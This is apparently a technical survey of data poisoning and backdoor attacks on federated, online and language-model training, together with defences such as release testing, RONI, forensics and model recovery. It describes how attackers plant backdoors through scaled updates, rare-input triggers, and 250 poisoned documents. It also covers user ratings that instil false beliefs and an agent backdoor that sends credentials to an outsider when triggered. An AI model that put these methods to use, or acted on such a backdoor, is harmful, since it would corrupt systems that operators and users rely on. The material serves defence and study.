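Dong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning*, proved that Byzantine participants can make regret arbitrarily large if the server uses the plain average. With robust rules such as the median, the trimmed mean or Krum, regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Their example, applied to the mail filter, has two honest participants and one Byzantine participant. One honest participant favours a threshold of 4 and the other favours 6, so the best threshold is 5. The filter starts at 6,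 and the Byzantine participant copies whoever favours 6. Two of the three messages are then always identical, so the geometric median keeps the threshold at 6 in every round.

The honest participants' average loss is 1 at 6, but would be ½ at 5. The filter therefore adds ½ to the loss in each round, which comes to 500 after 1,000 rounds and 5,000 after 10,000. Differences between honest participants impose the same limit on ordinary training, where it leaves a fixed error in the final model. In online learning, that error adds to the operator's loss in every round.

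How steeply regret rises depends on the aggregation rule and the number of attackers. For the trimmed mean, the part of the regret bound that grows with T is about 43 times as steep when 40% of participants are Byzantine as when 10% are.

A better guarantee is possible if the honest participants all draw their data from one source that never changes. Dong, Wu and colleagues summarise this case in a poster, *Distributed Online Learning with Adversarial Participants in an Adversarial Environment*. If each honest participant also uses momentum, a robust rule keeps regret, now measured on the expected loss, to order √T. However, operators usually retrain continually because their data change.

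*Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Online Resource Allocation* (2025) considers agents that divide a limited resource among themselves without a server. In the worst case, regret also grows in proportion to time, as does the total amount by which the agents exceed their shared limits.

### False knowledge through users' ratings

Companies that run chatbots periodically retrain them on feedback from ordinary users, who mark answers as good or bad. Users can't write the model's answers themselves, but *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that they can ask the model to say what they want and then rate it. Collecting ratings instead of users' own data may therefore protect the model less than it appears to, even though one person's ratings should be lost among everyone else's.

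The attacker wants to train the model to treat an invented animal, the wag, as real. Asking about wags directly produces no false answer to reward, since the model will respond that it doesn't know of any such animal. Ordering it to describe a wag doesn't help much either, because training on an answer the model was already certain to give changes it very little. So the attacker tells the model to flip a coin and, depending on the result, either describe the wag or deny that wags exist. The model gives each answer roughly half the time, and the attacker marks the false one as good and the true one as bad.

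The researchers simulated this with Zephyr-7B, a small open model, and 2,000 ratings, of which 200 came from the attacker. After retraining the model, they asked it to choose between a true and a false statement about wags, without mentioning coins. It chose the false one 51% of the time, up from 5% before the attack, or 65% if the attacker had added the question "What is a wag?" to the original request. Its score on a test of general knowledge hardly changed.

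Two other attacks are more worrying because they concern real things. In the first, the same number of ratings raised the model's preference for false financial headlines, such as one reporting a 9% fall in the US stock market, from 34% to about 81%. In the second, the attacker rewarded code that skips a security check when connecting to a website, and the model then wrote code with this flaw in 60% of its answers to open-ended programming requests.

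Honest ratings offered little protection. When 100 hostile ratings were mixed with 10,000 honest ones, the model still preferred the false headline 73% of the time. The number of hostile ratings mattered much more than their share. The opposite is true of the anomaly detector, where every honest reading pulls the centre back, so the attacker's share limits how far the centre can move. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the honest ratings, which are mostly about other subjects, neither support the false claim nor count against it. If so, adding more of them helps very little.

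The attack mostly failed when the model had to answer open questions about wags or the stock market, without a list of choices. The model went back to its old answers in every test with up to 5,000 ratings. With 10,000 ratings, half of them hostile, it gave false answers in only 16% of cases, and an attacker is unlikely to supply half of a large company's feedback. The insecure code spread more easily, probably because the model already knew how to write it and only had to prefer it.

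The result also depends on how the model learns from ratings. Most of the experiments used KTO, which learns from individual answers marked good or bad. With DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, the model chose the false statement in 11% of cases and gave it in 5% of open answers. Hillel and colleagues call the two methods comparable, but on these figures DPO was far less affected.

The models trained in these experiments had only about seven billion parameters. GPT-5, a larger model, followed the coin-flip instruction and gave the false answer 43% of the time, so an attacker could obtain false answers to reward. This doesn't show whether retraining on those ratings would change a model of that size, and commercial systems may filter feedback in ways that outsiders can't test.

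The experiments covered only one retraining. In a deployed system, a model that has absorbed part of a false claim would repeat it to other users, and some of them might believe it and rate it highly. Those honest ratings would then be used to train the next version. The experiments did not measure whether the error would grow this way.

The most useful number for an operator is probably the hundred hostile ratings that were enough to sway the main test. One person could supply them in an afternoon. If the operator uses at most five ratings from any account, the attacker needs 20 accounts, which are still easy to get. A limit on how many ratings about one narrow subject can enter a single retraining would be harder to evade, because extra accounts don't raise it. It would also slow down honest corrections on that subject, so an operator might prefer to have a person review any subject that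 suddenly attracts many similar ratings.

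## Errors that appear only on chosen inputs

Suppose one law firm sends 0.1% of the mail that reaches a filter, and retraining leaves the filter blocking all of it. Overall accuracy is

(share of other mail × accuracy on it) + (share of the firm's mail × accuracy on it).

Even if the filter previously classified all of the firm's messages correctly, its accuracy falls by only 0.1 percentage points. For a filter that is right 98% of the time, chance alone moves the accuracy measured on 10,000 messages by about 0.14 points. If the same retraining raised accuracy on all other mail by 0.2 points, the operator would see overall accuracy rise.

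A Byzantine participant can cause such an error by changing only parameters that few inputs use. In a filter that adds up word weights and blocks messages scoring above 5, raising the weight of the firm's name to 6 blocks every message that contains it without affecting other mail. Large neural networks have a lot of spare capacity for such special cases. Guarantees for robust aggregation rules don't help much, because they limit the honest gradient, which is an average over all honest data and can be small even when the model is wrong on a few inputs.

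Accuracy can also hide much larger errors. In *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) fine-tuned two small language models to classify security alerts as benign or malicious. The training data contained 1,000 correctly labelled alerts and 100 malicious alerts from a user called Alice that were labelled benign. Fine-tuning raised the models' accuracy from 18.0% and 17.3% to 82.7%, but both classified every malicious alert from Alice as benign.

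The paper presents this as a blind spot for one user, but the figures also fit models that gave every alert the same label. Most alerts in the data were benign, and the two scores, 17.3 and 82.7, add up to exactly 100. The untuned model with the lower score may have called every alert malicious, and the poisoned models may have called every alert benign. A team that looked only at the improved score would have missed the problem in either case.

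### One participant in one round

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, showed that a single participant could plant a backdoor in a single round. In their first system, 100 participants trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, with ten taking part in each round. The attacker tried to make the model classify cars with an unusual feature, such as green paint or a racing stripe, as birds.

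The attacker first trained a model that made this error and still labelled other pictures correctly. The server multiplied every update by 1/100, so the attacker multiplied its own by 100 before sending it. Late in training, the honest updates are small and mostly cancel out, so the shared model became nearly a copy of the attacker's.

The second system predicted the next word in Reddit posts. It had about 83,000 participants, 100 of whom took part in each round. The attacker chose which word the model would suggest after a phrase such as "pasta from Astoria is". Right after the attack, the shared model in both systems made the chosen error on almost every targeted input, while its accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed the same. The attacker did not have to alter any inputs afterwards, because green cars and restaurant reviews occur naturally.

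A single round of data poisoning without scaled updates failed because averaging diluted it. Over 100 rounds, attackers who scaled their updates and controlled 1% of the image system's participants did as well as data poisoners who controlled 20%. In the Reddit system, eight participants out of 80,000 were enough for 50% success when they scaled their updates. The paper gives the number of data poisoners needed for the same result as 400 in one place and 2.5%, or about 2,000, in another.

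The backdoors planted early in training disappeared quickly because honest updates were still large and overwrote them. Backdoors that relied on a common phrase also faded faster than those that relied on a rare one. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word, made up 94% of the Reddit model's parameters, and participants changed only the embeddings of words in their own posts, so the embeddings of rare words stayed as the attacker had set them.

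### What size limits and noise do

A server can easily shrink an update that has been scaled up a hundredfold. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019), Sun, Kairouz and colleagues tested two defences on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters from 3,383 people. The server drew 30 participants per round, and one attacker in every round tried to make the model read certain people's 7s as 1s. Honest participants could hold correctly labelled examples of the same 7s.

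Capping each update at length 3 stopped the attack. It caused almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, because about 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2 in most rounds. A cap of 5 was too loose to stop the attack. Adding a little random noise to every parameter then weakened the attack further, again with little loss of ordinary accuracy.

A simple model shows why a cap works here and where it stops working. With a cap of C and n participants per round, one attacker can move the model towards the error by at most C/n in each round. Suppose that honest updates undo a fraction ρ of the accumulated movement each round. The movement then levels off where the two balance, at

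C / (n × ρ).

With C = 3 and n = 30, the attacker adds at most 0.1 per round. The table gives the limit, in the same units as the cap, and how long the error takes to halve after the attacker leaves.

| Share undone per round (ρ) | Limit on the movement | Rounds until half is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 14 |
| 1% | 10 | 69 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 693 |

Real networks are more complicated than this model, but the model includes the factor that matters most, which is how strongly honest data affect the network's behaviour on the chosen inputs. If the effect is close to zero, a cap only slows the attack. Noise probably helps for a related reason. It disturbs all parameters alike, and honest training keeps repairing ordinary behaviour but has no examples with which to repair the backdoor.

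Stronger defences tend to reduce ordinary accuracy more. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) compared three levels of defence against two Reddit backdoors. With a size cap alone, the backdoors worked 62% and 60% of the time. Adding a little noise lowered this to 57% and 55%, and adding enough to give participants formal privacy lowered it to 45% and 43%. On another task, that much noise cut ordinary accuracy to 62%, well below what the lighter defences achieved. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had found the same trade-off with 1,000 participants per round. Their attack still worked when attackers made up at least 5% of a round, and any cap and noise strict enough to stop it badly damaged the word predictor.

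### Backdoors on rare inputs

In *Attack of the Tails* (2020), Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues chose inputs that honest participants almost never hold, so ρ was very small. They collected pictures of Southwest Airlines planes, which do not occur in CIFAR-10, and labelled them as trucks. They also labelled 7s from nineteenth- and twentieth-century Swedish church records as 1s, and positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative. Two other tasks used photographs of people in traditional dress and sentences about Athens.

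Across the five tasks, attackers needed to make up only 0.5% to 1% of participants. The researchers then tested size caps, weak noise, Krum, MultiKrum and the geometric median as defenses. Attackers who could send false updates and kept them within a suitable distance of the shared model got past all of these. Krum sometimes made matters worse by choosing the attacker's update and ignoring the honest ones. Attackers who could only poison data got past the size cap and the geometric median, but Krum and MultiKrum usually blocked them on the image task.

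When honest participants held half of the Southwest pictures with correct labels, the attack was weaker but still fairly strong.

Blocking the attack also harmed honest participants. In one test, ten honest participants held correctly labelled Southwest pictures, and Krum never selected an update from any of them. In another, one honest participant held 588 correctly labelled pictures of planes from WOW, a different airline. Krum kept the backdoor out but also rejected this participant, and the finished model recognised WOW planes poorly. Adding noise reduced accuracy on Southwest planes more than on ordinary pictures.

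Wang and colleagues also proved that checking a network for backdoors is NP-hard, even if the operator has a function that gives the correct answer for every input. No known method can quickly decide in all cases whether the network ever disagrees with that function, and one is unlikely to exist. Because this is a worst-case result, tests may still find particular backdoors, but the operator cannot rely on a complete check.

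### How long backdoors survive honest retraining

*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) notes that honest updates can eventually erase a backdoor when only one participant attacks. But newer attacks last much longer than the early ones.

In *SPA* (2025), three Byzantine participants attacked between rounds 2,000 and 2,100 of a 3,000-round run. The backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time 900 rounds after they stopped. The attack ties its trigger, the feature that sets off the error, to features the model already associates with the false label, so honest training is unlikely to remove it. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) reports a similar result. Its attackers left after 400 rounds, and their backdoor held steady for over 1,000 more, while two older kinds of backdoor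 gradually declined.

Weaker attacks can outlast stronger ones. In *STAIN-FL*, Kaur, Mohan and colleagues (2026) simulated four agencies that jointly train a detector for crimes and accidents on surveillance video. One compromised agency taught the detector to treat such events as normal in dark scenes. It altered only the parameters that had changed least, which honest agencies would be less likely to overwrite.

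| | Occasional attack | Attack in every round |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in ordinary accuracy, points | 1.7 | 7.5 |
| Dark incidents missed at the peak | 56.7% | 77.1% |
| Rounds until under 25% missed, at one setting | 250 | 53 |

The constant attack did more damage at its peak but was easy to notice and faded quickly. The occasional attack kept the share of missed incidents above 25% for 336 rounds, averaged over all settings. Accuracy in this system fluctuated by 2 to 3 points even without an attack. However, one compromised agency in four is a large share, and the server used only plain averaging or a variant that keeps each agency's model close to the shared one.

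The operator can also retrain the model on its own trusted data after each round. Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hammer and Anvil* that this complements the limits on updates. Caps and outlier filters stop false updates that lie far from the honest ones, and retraining removes backdoors that changed the model only slightly. Either method alone misses a range of attacks. The researchers broke 13 existing defences with at most four Byzantine participants out of 20, and in some cases with one.

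The paper's best three combinations withstood every attack tested, including those by attackers who knew the rule and saw all honest updates before sending their own. The trusted data made up about 4% of the training set and came from the same source as the participants' data. The paper leaves it as a conjecture that the two methods always overlap. Retraining on the trusted data might leave a backdoor such as the Southwest one in place if those data contain nothing resembling the chosen inputs.

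### The 250-document study

The clearest evidence of how few examples a backdoor can need comes from language models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of this. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text.

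The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into that text. Each contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. A successfully poisoned model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

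The researchers think that larger models offset the extra dilution by learning more from each example. The number 250 is probably not universal. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on its size and how far training has progressed.

This result concerns pretraining rather than retraining. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict text taken largely from the public web. The team found the same pattern when it fine-tuned existing models, including Llama 3.1 8B, which it trained to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

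This finding is a problem for defences that limit the Byzantine share f/n. Suppose a defence guarantees good results as long as Byzantine contributors supply less than 0.1% of the text. The 250 documents are about 600 times below that limit, so the guarantee holds, but the backdoor still works. Average error on honest text barely changes because that text does not contain the trigger. As the dataset grows, f/n shrinks and the guarantee looks stronger, even though the attacker needs no more documents than before. A limit on the number of documents from each source, like the earlier limit on ratings, does not loosen as the dataset grows.

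Souly and colleagues found that further clean pretraining slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. They did not test whether backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a different backdoor, inserted by a supplier into a finished model, survives further training. This backdoor made the model try to send a file of credentials to an outsider when a certain comment appeared in code.

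A developer unaware of this then trained the model to fix software, first by fine-tuning it on examples of good work and then by rewarding success (reinforcement learning). The table shows the share of triggered cases in which the model tried to send the file.

| Model | As supplied | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
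| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |
| 7 billion, hardened by the supplier | not given | 74% | 76% |

Fine-tuning accounted for most of the reduction in backdoor behavior, and reinforcement learning for almost none. In the last row, the supplier had not seen the developer's data but had prepared the backdoor to withstand this kind of training. Each figure comes from 100 test cases, so differences of a point or two are not meaningful. The models never sent the file in the 100 matching cases without the trigger.

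### When clean data strengthen the poison

Clean data usually weaken a poison or leave it unchanged, but in *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where clean data make it work. In their main experiment, they told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, for a user called Michael. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction. A copy fine-tuned on both sets answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

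Three other experiments gave similar results. One poisoned the training data with outdated bird names, which made the model talk like someone from the nineteenth century. Another paired examples of cheating on tasks with an instruction that invited it. The last trained an image classifier on the digits 0 to 4, labelled as 7s whenever they carried a white patch, and tested whether it would misread other digits with the patch.

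| Unwanted behaviour when the trigger is present | Poison alone | Poison with clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Nineteenth-century manner | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Patched digits read as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |
| Harmful or hostile answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a small regression model. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael always appears together with the number task, so training cannot tell which of the two goes with German. It mostly attributes German to the task, which ordinary conversation does not involve. Clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the explanation. With p poisoned and k clean examples, the share of the behaviour that the model picks up is

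1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × k)),

where q, between 0 and 1, is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, and a and c are constants. With the paper's illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the formula gives 3% for the 5,000 poisoned lists alone and 76% with the 100,000 clean ones.

The formula also fits two other findings. Replacing the clean lists with general instructions, which makes q close to zero, brought the German answers back to 0%. Even with 100,000 clean lists, the model needed about 500 poisoned ones. But the formula doesn't explain why one model learned the behaviour from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data. The language models were small, and the researchers did not test pretraining.

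An operator who checks a contributor's data by training a test model on that data alone could therefore find nothing wrong. In federated learning, the honest participants might supply the clean examples the poison needs to work, although the experiments did not cover that case.

### Language models trained by strangers

A language model can acquire a backdoor during federated fine-tuning even when no Byzantine participant sends false updates. According to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), the main result of *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) is that a backdoor worked more than 85% of the time with less than 10% of the training data poisoned. The poisoned examples were scattered among ordinary participants, who trained on them in good faith, and existing federated defences missed the backdoor.

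Those defences look for participants who differ from the rest. If every participant holds a similar small share of poisoned data, every update shifts in the same direction, and so does their median. *FedGraph* (2026) describes the effect of backdoors on federated fine-tuning as underexplored and proposes a new aggregation rule to defend against them.

Some projects train a language model on computers belonging to people who don't know each other. A large model may not fit on one machine, so each participant can hold a few of its layers and pass intermediate results along a chain. Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, gave an attacker one stage in the middle of the chain. The attacker controlled neither the data nor the rest of the model, yet planted a backdoor that still worked in 60% of cases after safety training. An aggregation rule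 can't help if only one participant computes each stage, because the server has no other update for that stage to compare.

*Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training* (2026) considers small language models trained on phones and similar devices that are only sometimes available. It argues that detectors which track each participant over time fail in this setting because they collect too little data on each one. It proposes training several small models on partly overlapping groups of participants and looking for disagreement, since poisoning makes independently trained models diverge on average. To detect a backdoor, the operator would probably also need test inputs close to the trigger, because the models might otherwise agree on every input tested.

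Few strangers have had much reason to attack such networks so far. *Hail to the Thief* (2025), a study of attacks on decentralised reinforcement learning, identified only a few test deployments and no active system that paid its contributors.

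## Testing a retrained model and repairing it

In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its Twitter conversations as they happened. Users poisoned it in less than a day, and Microsoft took it down. NIST's catalogue of attacks (2025) records this case and large campaigns in which attackers sent millions of emails to mistrain Gmail's spam filter. An operator who retrains in batches can test each new version before the public uses it. Nobody could do this with Tay, because its answers changed as soon as it learned something.

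### A release procedure

No aggregation rule stops every false contribution, so the operator should assume that some got through and take these steps before each release:

1. Keep a set of trusted data out of training.
2. Compare the new model with a fixed reference model, as well as with the last version.
3. Test it on subgroups of inputs separately.
4. Run it in parallel with the current model on live inputs.
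5. Release it to a few users, and then to the rest in stages.

*AI Data Security* (2025) advises operators to validate a model each time they add new data or user feedback to it, and to keep training and evaluation data separate. The US National Security Agency published it with two other US agencies and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. An operator that expects Byzantine participants therefore has to choose and label the test messages itself, because messages from contributors may carry the same false pattern as the training data, as the validation X-rays did in the heart experiment. The operator also can't test on trusted data that the server used during training, for instance to score updates, because that use alone may make the model do well on those examples.

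The fixed reference matters because small losses add up. Suppose the operator accepts any release that is at most 0.5 points less accurate than the one before. A filter that starts at 95% and loses 0.5 points in each of ten releases ends at 90%. It then makes twice as many mistakes, yet every release passed. If the operator had compared each release with the original filter, the second would have failed because it was 1 point less accurate. This comparison can also catch attacks that move too slowly for the task-to-task check, which only compares neighbouring retrainings.

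Comparing accuracy alone is not enough. If the new filter gets 200 of 10,000 test messages wrong that the reference got right, and 200 right that the reference got wrong, the two are equally accurate but disagree on 4% of the messages. The operator should also limit how often the two disagree, and have someone read the messages that only the new filter got wrong.

A fixed reference also goes out of date. Last year's filter does badly on this year's spam, so a poisoned new filter could easily beat it there. One solution is to use two test sets. The new filter must do about as well as the reference on older messages whose correct labels haven't changed, such as invoices from long-standing suppliers, and it should do better on recent trusted messages. The operator can still replace the reference occasionally, but only after a full review, since replacing it automatically at every release would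 bring back the ten small losses.

### How much a test can detect

Measured accuracy varies by chance with the choice of test cases. For a model whose true accuracy is p, tested on n cases, the standard error is

√(p × (1 − p) / n).

At 95% accuracy, the standard error is 0.22 points on 10,000 test cases and 1.5 points on a subgroup of 200. A drop from 95% to 92% on that subgroup is therefore only about two standard errors, which could be chance. Reducing a subgroup's standard error to 0.5 points requires 1,900 cases.

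Testing both models on the same messages gives a much more precise comparison, because only the messages on which they differ matter. Suppose that, out of 10,000 messages, the new filter gets 70 wrong that the reference got right, and 20 right that the reference got wrong. Its accuracy is 0.5 percentage points lower, and the standard error of that difference is about √(70 + 20) / 10,000, or 0.095 points, so the loss is more than five standard errors. If the operator tested the two filters on separate samples of 10,000, the same loss would be only 1.6 standard errors.

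Severe errors can be detected with far fewer test cases. The law firm that sends 0.1% of the mail would have about ten messages in a test set of 10,000. If a filter that is normally 95% accurate blocks all ten, chance is not a plausible explanation. But someone has to check that firm's mail separately to notice. If every conceivable subgroup is tested, some will look bad by chance. With 50 subgroups and an alarm at two standard errors below normal, about one will raise a false alarm at each release.

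A parallel run can find subgroups that nobody thought of. The new filter receives the same live mail as the current one, but only the current filter's decisions take effect. The operator can see where the two disagree without labelling anything. Suppose the filters process 100,000 messages a day and disagree on 1,000. If the new filter blocks all 100 messages from the law firm and the current one delivers them, those messages make up a tenth of the disagreements but only a thousandth of the mail. Sorting the disagreements by sender would put the firm near the top of the list.

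In a staged release, perhaps 1% of users get the new model first, then 10%, then everyone, while the operator keeps the old version ready. An unnoticed error then reaches fewer people, and some of them will complain because they know what mail they were expecting. These precautions do little against a backdoor whose trigger hasn't appeared yet, because the attacker can wait until the model is in use everywhere.

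### Rejecting contributions that do measurable harm

The operator can also test contributions one at a time before training on them. Nelson and colleagues proposed this in 2008 as a defence against their own attacks on SpamBayes, and called it Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. For each incoming message, the operator:

1. draws 20 training messages and 50 validation messages at random from existing mail
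2. trains one filter on the 20 messages, and another on the same 20 plus the new message
3. counts how many more validation messages the filter with the new message gets wrong
4. does this five times, averages the results, and rejects the message if the average harm is too large.

The tiny training set makes the effect of one message visible. Among 10,000 messages, a single extra one would change almost nothing.

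Nelson and colleagues tested this on 120 ordinary spam messages and 105 messages from variants of the dictionary attack, which fills spam with words that also occur in legitimate mail. Each attack message, when added to the training set, reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, and no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. In this test, any limit between those figures would have caught every attack message and rejected no ordinary spam. The experiment was small and preliminary. Each validation set had about 25 legitimate messages, so a loss of 4.4 is large, and ordinary spam can appear quite harmful when the filter is trained on 20 messages.

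RONI failed completely against the focused attack, which aims to block one future message. RONI can only measure harm to mail that the operator already has, and hardly any of that mail contains the names and product terms that such an attack relies on. The scores of those words can therefore change a great deal without affecting any decision on the validation messages.

A backdoor gets through for the same reason unless the validation data happen to contain the trigger. RONI is also slow, because screening 10,000 messages takes at least 50,000 small training runs.

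NIST lists several successors to RONI, which it expands as Region of Non-Interest. Some need less computation, while others look for outliers, group examples by how the model represents them internally, or correct labels that were probably flipped. For network intrusion detection, one method trains several models and treats disagreement between their predictions as a warning. NIST notes that cleaning the training data works better when the attacker controls a fairly large share of it, and less well against stealthy attacks. In federated learning, the nearest equivalent is to score each update on trusted data. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr defeated one such defence on every dataset they tried, so this scoring is best used as one filter among several.

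### Finding when an error entered, and from whom

When someone reports a wrong decision after release, the operator has to find out when the error entered the model and whose contribution caused it. That is possible only if the operator has kept the right records:

- every example or update, with its source and the time it arrived
- which of them went into which version of the model, including old examples used again
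- every released model, along with the training program, its settings and its random seeds
- the decisions the model made in use, and the inputs behind them.

*AI Data Security* recommends keeping the history of the data in a signed, append-only ledger so that nobody can alter it unnoticed.

Saved versions of the model let the operator quickly find when an error first appeared. If the filter blocks a firm's mail today and did not a year ago, the operator can test the version from six months ago, then the one halfway through the remaining period, and so on. Searching fifty weekly versions this way takes at most six tests and no training. The search assumes that the error stayed once it appeared. It works badly for drift, where each version is only slightly worse than the one before.

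Suppose the search leads to one week's data, which came from 64 sources. The operator can retrain without half of them and see whether the error goes away, then repeat the test on the half that caused it. If a single source is responsible, six retrainings identify it. Statistical methods can do some of this without retraining. NIST describes poison forensics, which starts from an attack noticed while the model is in use and traces it back to the malicious training examples. *Delta-Influence* (2024) uses influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular prediction.

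In federated learning, the operator can examine participants' updates but not their training examples. *FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) describes a detector that predicts each participant's next update from its earlier ones and flags a participant whose updates repeatedly fail to match. Network addresses and patterns of use can also help to expose fake accounts. But such detectors need many updates to decide with confidence, and by then the attacker has often already poisoned the model. If the server uses secure aggregation, it cannot examine individual updates.

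Storage is a further problem. Cao and colleagues estimate that a million participants, each taking part in 100 rounds, would produce about 100 TB of logged updates for a small image network. For a model with seven billion parameters, the log would take roughly 2.8 million TB, unless participants trained only a small part of the model. *FedTrident* (2026) stores one running total per participant instead of every update, which would reduce the 100 TB to about 1 TB. The logs can also reveal private data, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that keeping them creates a new risk if someone breaks into the server after training. *PDLRecover* (2025) proposes a way for participants to rebuild a model together without revealing their updates to each other.

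### Going back to an earlier version

Rollback means restoring a saved model from before the attack. It takes minutes, and it should usually be the first response because it stops the wrong decisions while the operator investigates. The model loses everything it has learned since that version, including what it learned from honest participants. Cao and colleagues point out that the operator may also not know when the attack began. If attackers took part from the first round, no clean version exists.

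Restoring the model doesn't reverse the decisions the bad version made. The operator should run the restored filter over the messages that the bad one blocked and deliver the legitimate ones. The operator should also remove any training labels that came from the bad model's decisions, or the next retraining will teach the model the same error.

### Rebuilding without starting again

The obvious way to keep the honest contributions is to remove the attackers and retrain from scratch. This may be practical for a company with its own data and computers, but in federated learning every remaining participant has to repeat all its work, and some phones will no longer be available.

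Subtracting the attacker's past updates from the model takes less computation, but it can overcorrect if done late. In the earlier mail filter example, one false gradient of −60 raised the threshold from 5.0 to 8.0, and three honest rounds then brought it down to 5.5. Subtracting the attacker's 3.0 immediately after the attack gives exactly 5.0. Subtracting it three rounds later gives 2.5, which is five times as far from the right answer as doing nothing, because the honest participants had already corrected most of the error. *FedTrident* uses subtraction in a system that classifies road conditions, and the arithmetic suggests that this approach suits attackers whom the server catches quickly.

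Replaying the recorded honest updates without the attacker's gives the same 2.5, because the honest participants computed those updates from a model that the attacker had already shifted. Cao and colleagues tested this kind of replay on neural networks, and the resulting models did little better than guessing.

Their method, FedRecover, adjusts each recorded update before using it again. Write ḡ for the update a participant sent when the model was at w̄, and ŵ for the model at the same round of the rebuild. The server estimates the participant's new update as

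ĝ = ḡ + H × (ŵ − w̄),

where H is the curvature of that participant's error. In the threshold example the curvature is 1. A participant who favours 4.6 sent 3.4 when the threshold was at 8.0. If the rebuilt threshold is at 5.0, the estimate is 3.4 + (5.0 − 8.0) = 0.4, which is exactly what the participant would have sent.

A neural network's curvature is an enormous table of numbers, so the server approximates its effect from a few recorded changes in the model and the updates. Because errors in the estimates could build up, the server asks participants for real updates in the first 20 rounds, every tenth round after that, and the last five rounds, as well as whenever an estimate looks abnormally large. In a run of 2,000 rounds, the fixed schedule requires real updates in 222 rounds, 89% fewer than requesting them every round.

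In one test on handwritten digits, 40 of 100 participants had planted a backdoor that worked every time. After the server removed these attackers, FedRecover and retraining from scratch both produced models with a 7% error rate, and the backdoor worked 1% of the time. FedRecover saved participants 88% of the work of retraining on average. It also did about as well as retraining when the server had missed some attackers or removed some honest participants, but it did worse when the server used the plain average and missed 40% or more of the attackers. The proof that FedRecover's model ends up close to the retrained one assumes a bowl-shaped error function, the plain average and the removal of every attacker.

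Cao and colleagues also compared this with fine-tuning the poisoned model on clean data. Fine-tuning needed about 1,000 clean examples to do as well, and did much worse when those examples had a different mix of digits from the training data.

### What the different methods cost

Later methods try to store less or finish sooner. Crab, from *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), stores information from only selected rounds and participants and starts recovery from a chosen earlier model. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) divides recovery into windows, asks for real updates only at the start of each, and checks the estimated updates for abnormalities.

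FAUN, from Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery*, starts from the poisoned model instead of rebuilding it:

1. The server averages each attacker's last ten updates to estimate the direction in which it was pushing.
2. It adjusts that direction, within a limit, to do as much harm as possible on a small set of trusted data.
3. For about ten rounds, it subtracts the result from the model while the remaining participants continue training.
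4. The participants then train normally for about 40 more rounds.

Since attackers can't be identified in advance, the server has to keep the latest updates from every participant. Zhao and colleagues compared the methods on handwritten digits with 20 participants, six of them Byzantine. They used two attacks, one that lowered overall accuracy and one that planted a backdoor. FedEraser is an older method that combines the size of stored updates with the direction of new ones.

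| Method | Accuracy after general attack | Accuracy after backdoor attack | Backdoor still works | Time to repair general attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 70.4% | 97.8% | 99.8% | none |
| Retraining from scratch | 97.8% | 97.8% | 0.3% | 406 s |
| FAUN | 96.3% | 97.3% | 0.5% | 124 s |
| FedEraser | 95.3% | 91.8% | 1.1% | 490 s |
| Crab | 93.6% | 93.7% | 0.8% | 376 s |
| FedRecover | 92.7% | 90.4% | 0.5% | 790 s |

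In tests by FAUN's designers, FedRecover took almost twice as long as retraining, probably because the timing includes the server's work, which FedRecover increases to reduce the participants' work. It was also much less accurate than retraining, although the two were about equally accurate in tests by FedRecover's designers. Researchers tend to get the best results from their own method, so FAUN's lead needs an independent test. On the harder CIFAR-10 images, FAUN raised accuracy after a general attack from 31.3% to 82.2%, compared with 84.5% for retraining. In all these tests, the server had already identified every attacker.

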